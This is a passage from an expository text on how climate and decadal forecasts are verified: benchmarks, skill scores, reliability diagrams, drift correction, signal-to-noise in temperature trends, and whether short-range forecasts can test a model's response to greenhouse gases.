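Even a forecast of "no change" has a correlation of 0.84, because last year's temperature already includes nearly all the warming so far. Predicting half the variance of the noise raises the correlation only from 0.92 to 0.96, but it raises skill relative to the trend, shown in the last column, from 0 to 0.5. A comparison with a trend is therefore a better test of whether a model can predict the ups and downs.

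The trend line in the table uses the true slope, which no real forecaster would know. A fair benchmark would estimate the slope only from the years before each start date. A line fitted to the whole record is too hard to beat, because the fit includes the years it is meant to forecast.

A poor benchmark can also make skill seem to grow. Risbey and colleagues made 150 hindcasts, each up to twenty years long, using a statistical toy model with a warming trend of 0.02 °C a year. They measured skill against the range of temperatures in the unwarmed climate. For hindcasts with both an accurate starting state and the right forcing, skill was high at first and fell over about five years as the starting state lost its influence. Skill then slowly rose again, although the hindcasts' accuracy was no longer changing, because the benchmark left out the warming and became less accurate as the climate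 warmed.

### The same model with and without the observed start

To isolate the gain from initialisation, researchers use the model's own free-running simulations as the benchmark. The project asks each group for ten such runs from 1850 to 2030, made with the same model and the same forcing as the hindcasts. The score is then

gain from initialisation = 1 − (mean squared error of initialised runs / mean squared error of free runs)

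In the illustrative series, the average of many perfect free runs is the trend line, so the last column of the table gives this score.

The result is harder to interpret when the model is imperfect. Over forty years, the earlier model that warms by 0.03 °C a year instead of 0.02 °C has a squared error of 0.0233 in its free runs, of which 0.0133 comes from the wrong slope. If its initialised runs start each time from the correct level of warming but predict none of the noise, their squared error after drift correction is just the noise, 0.01. The gain is 1 − 0.01/0.0233 = 0.57, which is higher than in the table's last column, even though these runs have predicted no internal variability. The gain comes only from the observed starting state, which removes the excess warming that had built up in the free runs.

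That helps a user who needs a forecast, but it is no reason to trust the model's physics. The correlation helps to tell the two cases apart. In this example it is 0.92 for both sets of runs, because a wrong slope does not change it, whereas successfully predicting internal variability would have raised it.

Researchers can also score the predicted change since the start of the forecast instead of the predicted level. *Initialized decadal prediction for transition to positive phase*, a study of slow swings in the Pacific, subtracts the observed average of the 15 years before the start from the average predicted for years 3 to 7. A forecast then gets no credit for warming that had already happened by then, but it still gets credit for continuing the trend.

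### Probabilities and reliability

An ensemble also provides probabilities. If three runs out of ten have a cooler year, the simplest reading is a 30% chance of one. A common measure of such forecasts is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (p − e)²

where p is the forecast probability and e is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Researchers convert it into skill in the same way as before, by dividing by the benchmark's score and subtracting the result from 1.

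Critics of climate models often ask about drops in global temperature. In the illustrative series, the chance that next year will be cooler than this year is 44%. A forecaster who gives that probability every year has a Brier score of 0.44 × 0.56, or about 0.246.

A forecaster can easily beat the constant 44% without a climate model. A year well above the trend will probably be followed by a cooler one, because the next year's noise is unlikely to be as high. The chance of a cooler next year is Φ(0.8), or 79%, if this year is 0.1 °C above the trend, and Φ(−1.2), or 12%, if it is 0.1 °C below. Forecasts made this way, using only the trend and this year's temperature, score about 0.165, a third better than the constant 44%. Predicting a cooler year after an exceptionally warm one, such as 2025 after 2024, is therefore little evidence of a climate model's skill unless the model predicts such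 drops better than this arithmetic does.

Researchers check reliability separately, with a reliability diagram. They sort the forecasts into groups by stated probability, such as 0–20% and 20–40%. For each group they plot the average stated probability on the horizontal axis and the share of cases in which the event happened on the vertical axis. The points for a perfectly reliable system lie on the diagonal. If events with a stated chance of 10% happen 30% of the time, and events with a stated chance of 90% happen only 70% of the time, the points form a line flatter than the diagonal and the forecasts are overconfident.

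An ensemble is overconfident when its runs are too similar. In a reliable ensemble, the spread of the runs around their average should be about as large as the typical error of that average. Reliability alone does not make a forecast useful, though. The forecaster who says 44% every year is perfectly reliable, but the reliability diagram has only one point, on the diagonal, because the forecast never changes.

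With few forecasts, the diagram is very rough. Sixty start dates in five groups leave about 12 cases per group. If the true frequency in a group is 30%, the observed share has a standard deviation of 13 percentage points, so even a perfectly reliable system will have points well away from the diagonal. The ensemble's spread is also hard to judge from a short record. Shi, Schaller and colleagues found in *Impact of hindcast length on estimates of seasonal climate predictability* (2015) that seasonal forecast ensembles can appear too wide in a short set of hindcasts when longer sets indicate that they are too narrow. They consider twenty hindcasts too few to assess skill.

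### Sixty forecasts, six decades

Starting a forecast every year improves estimates of the drift and samples more starting conditions, but it cannot lengthen the historical record. Sixty years contain only six non-overlapping decades, so Keenlyside's objection to the 16 DePreSys forecasts still applies.

With sixty independent cases, a correlation above about 0.25 differs significantly from zero at the usual 5% level, but with six it has to exceed 0.81. The real number of independent cases lies in between and depends on how long fluctuations last, so researchers have to estimate it or use methods that resample whole blocks of years. A shared warming trend reduces independence further because it links every year in the record to every other.

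As *Evaluation of NMME temperature and precipitation bias and forecast skill* explains, the usual tests for a difference in correlation or squared error between two forecasting systems assume independent samples, but both systems are evaluated against the same observations. The sign test is a simple alternative. Researchers count how often system A comes closer to the observations than system B and compare the count with tosses of a fair coin. To be significantly better at the 5% level, A must be closer in at least 13 of 16 forecasts, or 39 of 60. The test ignores the size of the errors, so a system that is usually slightly better but occasionally terrible can pass. It also assumes that successive forecasts are independent, which overlapping forecasts are not.

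### Information from the future

Hindcasts rarely use only what forecasters could have known at the start, and volcanic eruptions are the clearest example. Modellers in the project supply the recorded volcanic aerosols to every hindcast, so a run that starts in late 1990 includes the aerosols from Mount Pinatubo, which erupted in June 1991. Boer and colleagues accept that this may slightly overstate skill. They expect little effect from other forcings, such as greenhouse gases, which change slowly over five or ten years.

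Giving every hindcast the same observed forcing, including later eruptions, makes models easier to compare. The free runs receive the same eruptions, so comparing them with the hindcasts is still a fair test of the gain from initialisation. Comparing the hindcasts with "no change" or a trend line is not fair, because neither benchmark includes eruptions that had yet to happen. The project also describes hindcasts without any forcing information from the future, but Boer and colleagues did not expect many groups to spend the computing time on them. Another set of experiments needs less computing and repeats the hindcasts for 1963, 1982 and 1991 without the eruptions of Agung, El Chichón and Pinatubo. A further experiment adds Pinatubo to a forecast from 2015 to find out how much an unforeseen eruption would alter it.

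Drift correction can use information from after the forecast date in a less visible way. In *Standard assessments of climate forecast skill can be misleading*, Risbey, Squire and colleagues (2021) examined nine models' forecasts, up to a year ahead, of the Pacific temperature index that defines El Niño and La Niña. They call a correction fair if it uses only information from before the forecast. Their fair version used each model's average error over 1982–1998 to correct forecasts from 1999 onwards. Their unfair version used the average error over the same later years in which they tested the forecasts.

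At six months ahead, the unfair version was more accurate than the fair one for almost every model, and for some models this was true in about 80% of the comparisons. After the fair correction, one model's forecasts were still about 1 °C too warm on average, twice the departure that defines an El Niño. This was mainly because the models' errors had changed between the two periods. At least for El Niño forecasts, then, it is unsafe to assume that such errors do not change considerably. Strobach and Bel (2015), in *Decadal climate predictions using sequential learning algorithms*, thought that assumption reasonable over a decadal prediction.

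Many researchers try to avoid the problem by leaving out the years around each forecast when they calculate its correction, and WMO guidance describes a version of this as best practice. Risbey and colleagues left out up to seven years and found that it made almost no difference, because the remaining years still contained the model's average error for that period. Applying the unfair correction to every model doesn't make comparisons between them fair either. Two models that were among the best after the unfair correction were among the worst after the fair one. With fair corrections, the models were generally not demonstrably better than a simple regression that predicts the index from its current value.

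The choice of test period also mattered. For forecasts of the onset of El Niño alone, Risbey and colleagues found that the models beat the regression in 1999–2016. When they swapped the periods, using the later years to correct the models and the earlier years to test them, the models did only about as well as the regression. In the original arrangement, the models' errors had shifted towards warmth, which would make the models appear better at predicting a warming such as El Niño.

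By this standard, the 1970–2016 average that Boer and colleagues recommend is unfair for hindcasts within those years, but not for real forecasts made afterwards. One reason to use the whole period is that the record is already short, and half of it would give an even poorer estimate of drift. Risbey and colleagues also acknowledge that the unfair method indicates how good the forecasts could be if the models' errors were eliminated. They expect the problem in all climate forecasts, but they measured it only for El Niño forecasts up to a year ahead. It could be larger or smaller for forecasts of global temperature over several years.

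Models are tuned to the same decades that the hindcasts cover, and no correction formula can undo this. A model built after 1998 may predict the 1997–98 El Niño well partly because its developers had studied that event. The only complete protection is to record the forecast before the outcome is known. The project's second component calls for groups to make new real-time forecasts every year, but each year adds only one case at each forecast range.

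## How can a thirty-year trend be predictable when next year is not?

Most climate scientists say that predicting next year's temperature depends on different information from predicting a thirty-year trend. Next year's temperature depends mainly on the current state of the ocean, while a thirty-year trend depends mainly on how much the forcing changes and how strongly the climate responds.

### Starting state and outside conditions

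*Climatic Predictability* (Lorenz, 1975) gave the usual account of the two kinds of climate prediction. The first follows the climate forward from its present state to find out, for example, whether next winter or the next century will be colder than this one. The second predicts the effect of changing an outside condition, such as doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. It does not give the order of events, and a scientist can make it without knowing whether the carbon dioxide will double.

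Chaos limits any forecast that relies on the starting state. In the atmospheric models of the time, small errors doubled every two to four days, and Lorenz inferred a limit of a few weeks for forecasts of day-to-day weather. Sea temperatures vary more slowly, so they might make seasonal or yearly averages predictable further ahead. The errors stop growing once a forecast is no better than a realistic state picked at random. For global annual temperature, the error is then only one or two tenths of a degree. Forced warming keeps increasing while greenhouse gas concentrations rise, so it eventually exceeds this error.

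Strobach and Bel (2015), in *The Contribution of Internal and Model Variabilities to the Uncertainty in CMIP5*, found this levelling off in initialised predictions. In runs of 11 models from 2006 to 2036, internal variability added almost the same amount to the spread of annual surface temperatures throughout the thirty years.

Lorenz also noted that people want to know how the climate of the next century will actually differ from today's, and that it would change somewhat even if carbon dioxide did not. A thirty-year projection can forecast real temperatures only if the forcing follows the assumed scenario and internal variability is small compared with the forced response. The second condition is easier to meet for the globe than for a region. Keenlyside pointed out that free-running simulations had not reproduced the full regional pattern of temperature trends over the previous thirty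 years, and that the observed pattern resembled internal variability.

### Why summer is an imperfect analogy

Climate scientists often answer this question with the example of the seasons. In January, nobody in London can tell whether 14 July will be warmer than 13 July, but anyone can predict that July will be warmer than January. Because the Earth's axis is tilted, London gets more sunlight in July, and over six months this change affects temperature much more than the weather does. A long-term change can therefore be predictable even when short-term changes are not.

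The seasons show that a chaotic system can respond predictably to forcing, but they do not show that today's climate models have the size of the response to carbon dioxide right. Summer can be predicted without a model because the seasons have recurred in every year on record, and Lorenz noted that such regular variations are predictable "by pure extrapolation". Thermometers have never recorded the effect of a doubling of carbon dioxide, so modellers have to calculate it, partly with empirical formulas for clouds and other small-scale processes. Lorenz warned that a formula which fits the data well may become poor outside the range of those data.

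Comparing January with July also makes the signal look too strong. If the average temperature rises by 13 °C over those six months, it rises by about half a degree a week, much less than the usual difference between a sunny spring day and a wet one. A year or two of global warming is more like that single week, and a colder day one week later is little evidence that summer will not come.

### How noise in a trend shrinks with time

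The illustrative series makes the argument exact. It warms by 0.02 °C a year and has independent noise with a standard deviation σ of 0.1 °C. Someone who fits a straight line through n years of it by least squares gets

slope = Σ(t − t̄)T / Σ(t − t̄)²

where T is the temperature in year t and t̄ is the middle of the period. The formula multiplies each year's noise by its distance from the middle, so an unusually warm or cool year near either end tilts the line most. The variances of independent noise add, which makes the variance of the slope σ²/Σ(t − t̄)². For n consecutive years, Σ(t − t̄)² equals n(n² − 1)/12. Hence

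standard error of the slope = σ√(12 / (n(n² − 1)))

Doubling a long period divides this error by about 2.8. The longer baseline contributes a factor of 2, because the same noise at the ends tilts a longer line less. Having twice as many years to average contributes the remaining factor of √2.

| Length of period | Standard error, °C per decade | Trend ÷ standard error | Chance of a falling trend, independent noise | Chance of a falling trend, persistent noise |
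|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.41 | 0.14 | 44% | 42% |
| 5 years | 0.32 | 0.6 | 26% | 28% |
| 8 years | 0.15 | 1.3 | 10% | 16% |
| 10 years | 0.11 | 1.8 | 3% | 9% |
| 20 years | 0.04 | 5.2 | under 0.001% | 0.05% |
| 30 years | 0.02 | 9.5 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

The row for two years shows the same 44% chance that one year will be cooler than the last. Over eight years, the true trend is 1.3 standard errors, and the fitted line slopes downwards about one time in ten. Over thirty years, the trend is 9.5 standard errors, and a falling line is practically impossible. The warming rate and the size of the noise are the same in every row.

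The 10% applies to a single eight-year period chosen in advance. A thirty-year record contains 23 overlapping eight-year periods, and on average about two of them will have a falling trend. A critic who searches the record for a cooling spell therefore has a good chance of finding one.

### Warm years in a row

The last column of the table assumes persistent noise, with a correlation of 0.5 between one year and the next. Persistence makes a one-year drop slightly less likely, since neighbouring years are more alike. Over longer periods it makes cooling spells more common, because a run of warm years at the start or cool years at the end can tilt the trend line downward. For an eight-year trend, persistence raises the standard error by 30% and the chance of a falling trend from 10% to 16%. For a thirty-year trend, it raises the standard error by 61%, but the trend is still 5.9 times its standard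 error.

A correlation of 0.5 is probably too high. In *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions*, Hawkins and Sutton (2009) estimated that year-to-year noise in global temperature averaged about 0.12 °C across 15 models and was about 0.10 °C in observations. For ten-year averages, the noise in the models was about 0.05 °C. If the noise were independent from year to year, that figure would be 0.12/√10, or about 0.04 °C. A correlation of about 0.3 would explain the difference. The observations gave only 0.02 °C for ten-year averages, but Hawkins and Sutton consider that figure very uncertain because the smooth curve they subtracted from a short record may have removed some real variability.

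Persistence helps in forecasting next year. If the correlation between successive years is 0.5, on average half of this year's departure from the trend will remain next year. But persistence also makes any given stretch of years less representative of the long run. Lorenz concluded that, in general, the easier it is to predict the climate from its present state, the harder it is to work out its response to changed conditions. Modellers can compensate by running longer simulations or more of them, but nobody can do the same for the observed record.

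### Cooling spells in runs that warm

Climate models also produce such spells. Nine of Schmidt's 55 runs cooled from 2000 to 2007. That is 16%, the same as the table's figure for persistent noise, but the match is partly luck because the models also differ in how fast they warm and how much they vary. Over the twenty years from 1995 to 2014, the trends ranged only from −0.04 to 0.42 °C per decade, and only one run cooled. That run came from a slowly warming model, whose five runs had trends between −0.04 and 0.19 °C per decade.

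Schmidt also counted how long the runs went without a new temperature record. In 95% of cases a new record came within eight years. When the new record had to beat the old one by at least 0.1 °C, enough to be clear in every observational dataset, 95% came within 18 years.

Easterling and Wehner (2009), in *Is the climate warming or cooling?*, fitted trends to every ten-year period in a large set of runs with high emissions. Surface warming had slowed after 1998, and some commentators were saying that the world had begun to cool. About 10% of the simulated decades between 2000 and 2050 had a falling trend, compared with about 5% over the whole century. There must therefore have been hardly any in the second half of the century, when warming is faster in that scenario. None of the runs included future volcanic eruptions, which would have added further cool spells. In one run, picked at random,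 temperature drifted slightly downwards from 2016 to 2031, yet the simulated world was about 4 °C warmer by the end of the century.

They also compared these trends with trends in control runs, which have no changes in forcing. None of the cooling decades lay outside the 95% range of the control runs. Only 26% of all the decades up to 2050 warmed strongly enough to lie outside it, so about three in four would not have been enough to show that the simulated world was warming.

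Santer, Mears and colleagues (2011), in *Separating signal and noise in atmospheric temperature changes*, tried to determine how long a record must be to distinguish a warming trend from natural variability. They used satellite measurements of the lowest few kilometres of the atmosphere from 1979 to 2010. For each period length, they divided the average observed trend by the standard deviation of trends in control runs. The ratio was about 1 for ten-year trends and more than 3.9 for 32-year trends. In one of the satellite datasets, ten-year trends ranged from −0.05 to 0.44 °C per decade, but every twenty-year trend was between 0.15 and 0.25 °C per decade.

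These ratios are lower than the table's partly because the noise persists from year to year. As the trend length increased from 10 to 32 years, the noise in the control trends shrank by a factor of just over four, whereas independent noise would have shrunk by a factor of almost six. For periods longer than 17 years, the average observed trend was consistently larger than 95% of the control trends. Santer and colleagues concluded that identifying a human effect on the temperature of this layer takes at least 17 years of data.

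That figure depends on the quantity, the rate of warming and the noise, so it is not a general waiting period for testing models. It also applies only to detecting whether there is any human effect. Checking the size of the effect takes longer. In the illustrative series with independent noise, a model that warms 20% too fast takes about 31 years to be wrong by two standard errors.

The calculation by Santer and colleagues also relies on climate models for the noise, which is awkward if someone wants to test those models. They compared the models' variability with observations and found it 10 to 20% too large on timescales of 5 to 20 years. The satellite record was too short to check longer timescales. But even if the real noise in 32-year trends were 50% larger than in the models, the signal-to-noise ratio would still be above 2.6.

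### Which uncertainty matters when

Internal variability is only one reason why a projection may miss. Hawkins and Sutton separated three sources of uncertainty, using 15 models and three emissions scenarios. They fitted a smooth curve to each run and treated the scatter around it as internal variability. The differences between models' curves under the same scenario gave the model uncertainty. The differences between the scenarios' average curves gave the scenario uncertainty. Assuming that the three do not affect one another, they added the variances:

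total variance = internal variability + model uncertainty + scenario uncertainty

They then divided the 90% range by the average predicted warming, since an error of 0.1 °C matters more when the expected change is 0.2 °C than when it is 1 °C. By this measure, internal variability quickly loses importance. Their figure of 0.05 °C for decadal noise in the models gives a 90% range of about 0.08 °C either way. If the world warms by 0.2 °C per decade, this is 40% of the expected warming after one decade, but only 10% after four.

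Disagreement between models shrinks far more slowly relative to the warming, because the models' curves spread apart as the world warms. Hawkins and Sutton cite other researchers' estimate that this disagreement is about 40% of the expected warming after twenty years and 25% after a century. The choice of scenario makes little difference for about thirty years, but an increasing difference after that. Total uncertainty in global temperature is therefore smallest, relative to the expected warming, about forty years ahead. For the British Isles, where internal variability is larger, the minimum comes after about 65 years.

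The exact position of the minimum is not well established. An earlier study with a very simple climate model estimated the contribution of internal variability after forty years at about 40% of the warming, whereas Hawkins and Sutton found 10%. They stress that they measured how much the models disagree, not how wrong they are. If all 15 models had the same error, they could agree closely and still miss the real temperature. Most of the remaining uncertainty in a thirty-year projection of global temperature is about whether the models respond correctly to forcing, so knowing next year's El Niño would barely reduce it.

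### The hard years in between

A forecaster may know a good deal about next year from the state of the ocean and about 2056 from the forcing, but less about the years just after next. Branstator and Teng (2010), in *Two Limits of Initial-value Decadal Predictability in a CGCM*, measured this in one climate model with two sets of forty runs. Within each set, the runs started from the same ocean state with slightly different atmospheres. One set had rising greenhouse gases, and the other kept the forcing at its level in the year 2000.

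The researchers calculated, in bits of information, how much the forty forecasts of temperature in the top 300 metres of the ocean differed from the range of states that the model's climate allowed just before the start. Roughly, one bit halves the number of possible states.

In every ocean basin, the information was high at first, fell, and then rose again. The part from the starting state faded to nothing over about a decade, while the part from the forcing grew from almost nothing and exceeded it after four to nine years, depending on the basin.

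The illustrative series can reproduce this U-shape. Suppose the noise has a correlation of 0.5, and forecasts start equally often from years 0.1 °C above and 0.1 °C below the trend. On average, 0.05 °C of that departure is left after one year, 0.025 °C after two and 0.0125 °C after three. Meanwhile the trend adds 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06 °C. The forecaster's information depends largely on the square of the predicted change from the original climate, and averaged over warm and cool starts the two squares simply add:

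year 1: 0.05² + 0.02² = 0.0029

year 2: 0.025² + 0.04² ≈ 0.0022

year 3: 0.0125² + 0.06² ≈ 0.0038

The second year is the hardest to predict, because by then most of the information from the starting state has been lost and little warming has built up. Forecasts improve in the third year entirely because of the trend, so the improvement gives a model no advantage over a benchmark forecast that also includes the trend.

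In real forecasts, which years are hardest to predict depends on the variable. Branstator and Teng (2012), in *Potential impact of initialization on decadal predictions as assessed for CMIP5 models*, compared 12 models and found that knowing the starting state could improve forecasts of upper-ocean temperature for about five years in the North Pacific and nine in the North Atlantic. The benefit fades sooner for surface temperature. *A Framework to Determine the Limits of Achievable Skill* finds that even an ideal starting state would substantially improve forecasts of annual surface temperature mainly in the first two years.

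Christensen, Berner and Yeager (2020), in *The Value of Initialization on Decadal Timescales*, call decadal forecasts hybrids of Lorenz's two kinds of prediction. They cite a comparison of four models in which the forced response dominated forecasts of sea surface temperature more than a year ahead. Using forecasts from 62 start dates, they found that the influence of the starting state lasts longer from some dates than from others.

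Most of these estimates come from studies of how well a model can predict its own behaviour, so they describe what would be possible if the real climate worked exactly like the model. If they hold for the real climate, a test of skill two to five years ahead covers a period for which there is little information for predicting surface temperature, so a model could do well at one year and at thirty years but poorly at three.

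### What a missed drop leaves open

A single cooler year also reveals little about the trend. Without any warming, the chance of a drop would be 50% instead of 44%, so a drop favours "no warming" by only 50 to 44. It is even less useful for choosing between two rates of warming, because at 0.03 °C a year the chance of a drop is still 42%. A free-running simulation's failure to show the drop is therefore almost no evidence against it. A warmer year likewise gives almost no support to a projection, since it favours warming by only 56 to 50.

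The signal-to-noise argument shows why a long-term response can be predictable, but it doesn't show that a particular model predicts that response accurately. If a model warmed by 0.04 °C a year, twice the true rate in the illustrative series, its thirty-year trend would be 19 times the standard error and would stand out from the noise even more clearly than the true trend.

In the satellite comparison by Santer and colleagues, the models' average trend was larger than the average observed trend at every length from 10 to 32 years, typically by 35 to 55% depending on the dataset. The observed trends were never low enough to be statistically unusual among the model runs, but they came closer as the period lengthened and noise obscured less of the difference. They suggest several possible reasons. Many of the runs left out cooling influences such as volcanic dust and some effects of aerosols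 on clouds, the satellite data may have been slightly too cool, and several La Niñas occurred by chance near the end of the record. Another possible reason is that the models responded incorrectly to forcing.

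## Do short-range forecasts test a model's response to greenhouse gases?

If a model responds too strongly or too weakly to greenhouse gases, decades of observations should reveal the error. Some researchers think seasonal forecasts could reveal it sooner. They argue that processes that shape this response, such as cloud formation, also affect a three-month forecast, which anyone can check within months.

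### Using seasonal forecasts to discount a projection

Palmer, Doblas-Reyes and colleagues (2008) made the best-known proposal in *Toward seamless prediction*. Seamless prediction means treating weather forecasting and climate projection as one problem, with shared models and tests. They suggested adjusting the probabilities in regional climate projections according to how reliable seasonal forecasts had been for the same region. They demonstrated this with rainfall, using hindcasts from DEMETER, a European set of several models, and projections from the IPCC's Fourth Assessment Report.

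The spread of an ensemble cannot reveal errors that all its models share. Palmer's slides for a talk, *Towards the Seamless Prediction of Weather and Climate*, give blocking as an example. A blocking high is a stationary area of high pressure that diverts the usual westerly winds, often for weeks, and can bring drought or winter cold. Climate models generally produce too few blocking highs, so their agreement about future rainfall in Europe may be misleading.

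The method starts with an event such as a dry summer, defined as one with rainfall in the lowest third of present-day summers. Forecasters draw the reliability diagram for seasonal forecasts of that event and fit a straight line to the points. A perfectly reliable system has a slope of 1, and a slope of 0 means that dry summers are equally common whatever the forecast. Each projected probability then moves to the value on the line:

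adjusted probability = 1/3 + slope × (projected probability − 1/3)

If the models project that 60% of summers late this century will be dry by today's standard, a slope of 0.25 reduces that figure to 40%, and a slope of 0 reduces it to 33%, the same as today. For dry winters in northern Europe, Palmer found the seasonal forecasts so unreliable that the strong probabilities in the projections had to be discounted.

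This differs from the short-term test because it requires reliability, which a forecast can have without skill. The method also grades a projection separately for each region and quantity. Weisheimer and Palmer (2014) found in *On the reliability of seasonal climate forecasts* that the reliability of one forecasting system ranged from very good to worse than useless, depending on the region and on whether it was forecasting temperature or rainfall.

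When the line is flat, however, the adjustment returns the present-day frequency, which resembles the "no change" forecast that Green and colleagues recommended for global temperature. A flat line shows only that the forecasts contain no usable information about rainfall, not that rainfall will stay the same. Palmer and Weisheimer (2012), in *On the Reliability of Seasonal Forecasts*, warned against relying on such corrections even for seasonal forecasts, because the corrected forecasts may contain little more information than the long-term average and may not stay reliable in new cases. The second risk also applies to projections of a much warmer climate, which is certainly a new case.

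### Internal variability or shared processes?

Scaife, Buontempo and colleagues (2009) objected to the proposal in a published comment. According to *A Simple Pedagogical Model Linking Initial-Value Reliability with Trustworthiness* (Palmer and Weisheimer, 2018), they argued that forecasts up to a season ahead only estimate future internal variability and are therefore largely irrelevant to whether the long-term forced response is right.

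A short-range forecast can test a process in a model even if it does not test the effect of changing the forcing. In *The benefits of a seamless approach to prediction*, Rodwell describes a chain that leads from emissions to climate change through fast physical processes, then connections between distant parts of the atmosphere, then interactions with the oceans, ice and living things. According to Palmer's slides, seamless methods can test at least the first three links. If one of these is faulty, the projected regional climate may be wrong even if the other links are sound. Passing the test does not show that the later links are correct.

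Stott and colleagues raised a related doubt in a 2016 review of extreme-event attribution, which estimates how much climate change has altered the odds of a heatwave or flood. They argued that a model can estimate this change correctly even for events that nobody could have predicted, so forecast reliability has no clear meaning for attribution. Palmer and Weisheimer disagree, because a reliability diagram also tests whether a model gives the long-term odds when no better forecast is possible. They are right about the diagram, but this only partly answers the doubt, because a model can give the correct long-term odds for every season and still be wrong about how greenhouse gases change those odds.

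Scaife and colleagues' objection is strongest for forecasts of a single season, when greenhouse gases hardly change. Over several years, hindcasts also contain some forced response. In *Toward Consistent Observational Constraints in Climate Predictions and Projections*, Hegerl, Ballinger and colleagues (2021) report that forecasts of North Atlantic surface temperature have high skill at times of strong forcing, and that major volcanic eruptions contribute a good deal of that skill. They conclude that the sources of skill in predictions and projections overlap.

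Models whose free-running simulations had a realistic layering of water density in the North Atlantic south of Greenland tended to predict surface temperature there more accurately for up to five years. The same layering affects how likely a model is to project a sudden collapse of the Atlantic's overturning circulation. Seamless prediction needs this kind of connection, but this one rests on six data points, and Hegerl and colleagues say it lacks robustness.

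### A ball, two channels and a fan

Nobody had explained clearly how unreliable forecasts could reveal a wrong forced response, so Palmer and Weisheimer made up a mechanical example. A ball falls into a funnel and lands near a ridge between two channels, each of which leads to a cup. In the model, a ball that lands to the right of the ridge ends up in the right-hand cup, but in the toy version of reality the channels cross, so it ends up in the left-hand cup.

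A fan represents greenhouse gases. While it is off, half the balls end up in each cup in both the model and reality, and the cups are in the same places, so the model's unforced climate is perfect. Switching the fan on blows the balls to the left. More of them then reach the left-hand cup in the model, but in reality more reach the right-hand cup. If the right-hand cup represents blocking, the model projects a decrease in blocking when it actually increases.

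Forecasts made before the fan goes on can reveal this error. Each forecast starts from an observed position of the ball, and Palmer and Weisheimer consider six groups of starting positions:

| Starting position | Model's probability of the left-hand cup | How often the ball really lands there |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% |
| B | 0% | 0% |
| C (near the ridge) | 50% | 50% |
| D (where the channels cross) | 100% | 50% |
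| E | 0% | 100% |
| F | 100% | 0% |

At position D the ball may be in either of the real channels, but the model has no crossing and always puts it in the left-hand one. If the six groups are equally common, the ball lands in the left-hand cup half the time whether the forecast probability was 0%, 50% or 100%, so the reliability line is flat. Palmer and Weisheimer conclude that reliability is a "necessary (but certainly not sufficient)" condition for confidence in a model's response to forcing.

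Accurate short-range forecasts are not sufficient to show that a model responds correctly to greenhouse gases. A model with the right channels but a fan that is too weak would forecast perfectly while the fan was off, but would underestimate the response to turning it on. Similarly, a seasonal forecast does not test whether a model has the right amount of extra heating from a doubling of carbon dioxide.

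The argument that reliability is necessary is weaker, because Palmer and Weisheimer built the toy so that a single fault, the missing crossing, spoils both the forecasts and the response. A different fault might spoil only the forecasts. For example, a model might include the crossing but give overconfident, and therefore unreliable, forecasts for balls that start very near the ridge. The fan would still shift the balls towards the correct cup.

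Some real forecasts fail this test. Palmer and Weisheimer examined rainfall forecasts for Europe from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), using 80 start dates between 1989 and 2008. Forecasts of dry weeks were reliable for days 4 to 11, but for days 12 to 18 the observed frequency of dry weeks barely changed with the forecast probability. They classed seasonal forecasts of dry summers in northern Europe as "dangerously useless", meaning that the event becomes less common as its forecast probability rises. They regard the projected response to forcing as untrustworthy in such places. In their 2012 paper, however, they found the centre's winter forecasts of unusually warm water in the central tropical Pacific almost perfectly reliable.

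### Fast errors and slow responses

Christensen and Berner (2019), in *From reliable weather forecasts to skilful climate response*, looked for a mathematical link between the two kinds of accuracy. The simplest case has only one temperature anomaly, T, which the climate loses at a rate k while a steady forcing f adds warmth:

dT/dt = f − kT

Without forcing, an initial anomaly T₀ decays to T₀e^(−kt) after t years. With steady forcing, the temperature rises until the loss equals the gain, which happens at

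T = f/k

A forecast and a forced response therefore both depend on k, which is why a link between them seems plausible. Physicists have long used a system's recovery from natural fluctuations to estimate how it will respond to a push. But halving k doubles the final response, which is proportional to 1/k, while hardly changing a short forecast, because the anomaly has had little time to decay.

Suppose two models start with a temperature anomaly of 0.1 °C, which decays at 5% a year in the first and 10% a year in the second. These rates correspond to average lifetimes of 20 and 10 years. After one year, 0.0951 °C remains in the first model and 0.0905 °C in the second. After ten years, 0.061 °C and 0.037 °C remain. If a steady forcing adds 0.05 °C a year, the first model eventually warms by 1 °C and the second by 0.5 °C.

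Two other models might differ only in a much faster process, with anomalies that last two months in one and one month in the other. The table compares the two pairs for the same starting anomaly and forcing, with all differences in °C.

| Lifetimes of an anomaly in the two models | Forecasts after two weeks | Forecasts after one year | Forecasts after ten years | Final response to forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
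| 20 years and 10 years | 0.0002 | 0.005 | 0.024 | 0.5 |
| 2 months and 1 month | 0.016 | 0.0002 | 0 | 0.004 |

A two-week forecast easily distinguishes the models with the short lifetimes, which respond almost identically to forcing, but it practically cannot distinguish those with the long lifetimes, even though one warms twice as much as the other.

One-year forecasts are not a practical way to test a model's response to greenhouse gases. If internal variability adds noise of 0.1 °C to each outcome, an analyst needs about 1,860 independent one-year forecasts to tell the 5% and 10% models apart by two standard errors. About 70 independent ten-year forecasts would be enough, but sixty years of observations contain only six separate decades. The models would be much easier to tell apart after thirty years of the steady forcing, because one would have warmed by 0.78 °C and the other by 0.48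 °C.

The real climate has a huge number of variables, and k becomes a matrix, which Christensen and Berner call J. It describes how a small disturbance to any variable changes all the others. Small errors in a forecast develop according to J, whereas the response to a steady forcing depends on its inverse:

error growth: dx/dt = Jx

final response: x = −J⁻¹f

J and its inverse have the same characteristic patterns, or modes, but a mode with rate λ in J has rate 1/λ in the inverse, so the fastest modes dominate short forecasts and the slowest usually dominate the forced response. A forecast therefore tests the response only if it runs long enough for the slow modes to matter. The same argument applies to a chaotic system, even though some disturbances grow for a while instead of fading.

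In a nonlinear climate, J changes with the state of the system, so Christensen and Berner replace it with an effective average. Their more general formula adds up the later effects of a small disturbance over all future times, and a forecast can check those effects only as far ahead as it runs. They tried the formula on Lorenz's 1963 three-variable model of convection. It predicted the average response of two variables well, even for a forcing of 10 units, compared with a natural standard deviation of about 9 in those variables. The formula missed the third variable's nonlinear response.

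### A reliable model that responds badly

Christensen and Berner tested the link between reliability and response with another of Lorenz's systems, from 1996. It has eight slow variables in a ring, each connected to 32 fast ones, and one time unit corresponds to about five days of weather. They treated the complete system as reality.

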